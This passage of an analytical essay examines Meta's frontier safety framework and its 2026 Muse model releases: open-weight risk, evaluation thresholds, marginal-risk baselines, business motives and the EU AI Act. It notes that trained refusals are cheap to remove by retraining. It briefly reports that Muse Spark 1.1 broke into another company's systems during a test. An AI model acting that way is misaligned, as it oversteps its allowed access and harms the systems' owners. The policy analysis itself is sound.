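Meta could get around this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but the model would then have to stay weak in those areas even when Meta's testers tried to teach it the missing knowledge. Meta could also give the weights only to vetted organisations, which counts as a separate kind of deployment under the framework.

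More worryingly, Meta could decide that few attackers would manage the retraining. Meta allows itself to consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get the computers, materials and laboratory. That is reasonable for biological weapons, which require more than a model, but it is a poor reason to trust trained refusals, which are cheap to remove.

### A narrower claim about limits

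If refusals offer no protection once the weights are public, publishing them can be safe only because of what the model can't do. Meta's argument still depends on such a limit, as Clegg's and LeCun's did. LeCun said that language models can't plan, and Meta now says, in effect, that a particular model can't substantially contribute to a short list of catastrophes, even if someone trains it further to make it dangerous.

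This version of the claim is much better because it concerns the abilities that matter to an attacker, so evaluating it does not require settling whether a model understands the world as well as a cat does. Meta can also find out that the claim is false before releasing the weights, while it can still act on the result.

The narrower claim also covers much less. Each rating applies to only one model, and the list of catastrophes may be incomplete. Meta acknowledges that it cannot have foreseen every threat.

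Meta also prepares a model for testing with the tools and software that exist at the time. For an open model, it would need to leave a margin for later improvements, but the 75% screen has no explicit margin. If a model scores 70% after Meta's additional training, Meta could release it without testing it on the realistic networks, even though a modest improvement in the surrounding software might raise the score above 75%.

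### What counts as a new danger

The "net new" criterion is Meta's version of the argument about marginal risk. Meta defends the four criteria as a way to base decisions on evidence and keep the framework practical. It says its other safety processes deal with serious harms that don't meet all four.

But the result of applying the criterion depends heavily on how Meta describes the harm. Criminals already shut down hospitals by locking their computers and demanding a ransom, so "a gang shuts down a hospital" is not new, but "a teenager with no training shuts down ten hospitals for $500" would be. Both descriptions could fit the same model. The criterion refers to scale, cost and the type of attacker, so Meta can choose the second description, and it mostly does so in its own list of catastrophes. A company that wanted a lower rating could choose the first.

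The criterion can also miss an increase in the number of attacks. If a model makes no attack easier but persuades three times as many people to try one, only the total is new, because each attack was already possible. Meta could deal with this by describing the catastrophe as the total harm from all the attacks, as it does with fraud.

Meta uses two different baselines for existing tools. The criterion compares the world with a model to a world without general-purpose AI. This baseline is fixed, so a strong Chinese model doesn't make a dangerous American one acceptable. But Meta defines its uplift experiments with a comparison group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so that baseline rises with every release.

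The two baselines can give very different results. Suppose that 5% of beginners complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 15% with the best open model already available, and 17% with Meta's new model. The new model more than triples the success rate compared with the internet alone, but adds two percentage points compared with the existing open model. The fixed baseline (the internet) better measures how dangerous the model is, while the rising one (the best open model) better measures how much difference its release would make. The framework has no rule for which to use when they conflict, so Meta could cite either.

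### The Muse models, April to October 2026

The decisions Meta has actually made are a useful check on the framework.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Weights | Meta's rating or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Private | Moderate or lower for a version that runs within Meta AI |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Public | Moderate or lower for chemical and biological risk |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Private | Meta would not say whether it would open the weights |
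| Muse Wonder | October 12 | Private | Security and performance |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | Public | Met the thresholds for release |

Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. On launch day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports.

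Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers all three risk areas, and its hacking tests include complex real-world challenges as well as puzzles. A companion document, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, rates a more powerful version moderate or lower, but that rating is for the model "when deployed within Meta AI", Meta's own assistant, and takes account of the safeguards there.

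The qualification matters because the model had extensive knowledge of biology. On VCT, a test of practical problems in virology, Meta recorded 49.7% for Muse Spark and 51.9% for the Contemplating version, compared with 49.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason not to treat such scores as proof of danger. But the scores suggest that the moderate rating was partly due to refusals and filters, which wouldn't protect a copy on someone else's computer. Meta therefore couldn't assume the rating would apply to an open release.

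Muse Glimmer, the first Muse model with public weights, is much smaller. It has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer. NVIDIA explains that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, that is, trained it to imitate the larger model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. When Glimmer came out, Wang said that Meta was preparing to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well.

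Two months later Meta did so, three days after announcing a much stronger model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Wonder as the company's most capable series, available only through Meta's own services. At first Meta didn't say whether it would publish Wonder's weights. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, later reported that Meta wanted to keep Wonder proprietary and that Wang had cited security and performance as reasons.

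Both words are ambiguous. "Security" might refer to what criminals could do with Wonder, or to protecting the weights from theft, which is what the word usually means in Meta's framework. "Performance" isn't obviously a safety reason. Wang may have meant that Wonder was too capable to give away, or that it works best on Meta's own computers. Neither word identifies a dangerous ability or a threshold that Wonder had crossed.

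Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it runs on two Apple desktop computers, so hardware would not be much of an obstacle to an organised criminal group. Because users might run it without filters, Meta gave it extra safety training. The company assessed it under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the successor to version 2, and reported that it met the thresholds for release.

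The additional training seems to have reduced the model's ability only slightly. Nathan Lambert, who analyses open models, thinks that Spark Open is simply Spark 1.2 with more safety training, and in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) he puts the loss at about one point on a combined index of ability. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards would survive retraining. Meta's announcement describes them as strong but gives no result for a retrained model. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for fine-tuning the model, which could also help someone remove its refusals.

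Meta should have given outside experts the full evaluation report before releasing the weights, while it could still act on their objections. Instead, it put detailed results in the model card and said that the full report would be available "soon". Under version 2, Meta was to update the risk report promptly after events such as a move from closed to open release or involvement in a major incident. Only ten weeks before it released the weights of Spark 1.2, Meta disclosed that its predecessor, Spark 1.1, had broken into another company's systems during a test. By the time outside experts read the full report, others will have copied the weights, which Unsloth already offers in a format for home use as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

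### Safety, business and European law

Meta's choices in October make sense as a safety policy. Lambert places Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, so releasing it probably added little to what attackers could already download. He ranks Wonder close to GPT-6 Astra on standard tests. If Wonder is also close to Astra at hacking, publishing it would have given everyone a model of the kind that took over AISI's hardest simulated network, months before they could have got one elsewhere.

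The same choices also make business sense. Meta sells access to Wonder, and other companies could sell the same model more cheaply if they had the weights. Meta gave up less by publishing Spark Open, because Spark 1.3 had already overtaken it. Spark Open's licence also protects Meta's income. Lambert reports that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to offer the model in its products, and that other model developers use such terms to get a share of what hosting companies earn. Publishing the weights also gains Meta developers who build on its technology, and Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar quality.

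Why Meta kept the original Muse Spark private in April is a little harder to explain by safety alone. Six months later Meta judged a newer version safe to publish after some more training, so it could probably have prepared the first one the same way. Safety might still explain part of the delay, because GLM-5.3 came out in August, and a model that would have led the open field in April added less to it in October. Meta was also free to keep a safe model private, since the framework only defines when a model is too dangerous to deploy and doesn't require the company to publish one.

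European law gives Meta another reason to care about the difference. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on their models. It exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence. When Meta released Spark 1.3, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. It excludes models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one.

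Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that amount in 2024, and Wonder almost certainly took far more. Constantin wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) that publishing the weights would decide how Meta files Wonder in Europe. The effect would probably be small, because a model with systemic risk loses the exemption whether or not its weights are public.

The exemption could matter more for the smaller models. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model of Glimmer's size trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the limit. Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would reach the limit at about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for its class. But it's doubtful that Spark Open's licence counts as free and open source, given its revenue limit and acceptable-use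 rules. The law may give Meta a modest reason to open small models under a simpler licence, but it doesn't explain why Meta opened Spark or kept Wonder closed.

Meta's decision about Wonder may eventually show which motive matters more. If Chinese developers stay four to seven months behind, they will publish a model as good as Wonder between about February and May 2027. Most of the marginal risk of releasing Wonder's weights will then be gone, at least for the abilities the two models share. If Meta still keeps the weights private, it will need to explain which danger remains or admit that it is protecting a product. If it publishes them, it will have to show that Wonder stays below the high level after retraining, because under the fixed baseline in version 2, an equally dangerous Chinese model would not justify the release.
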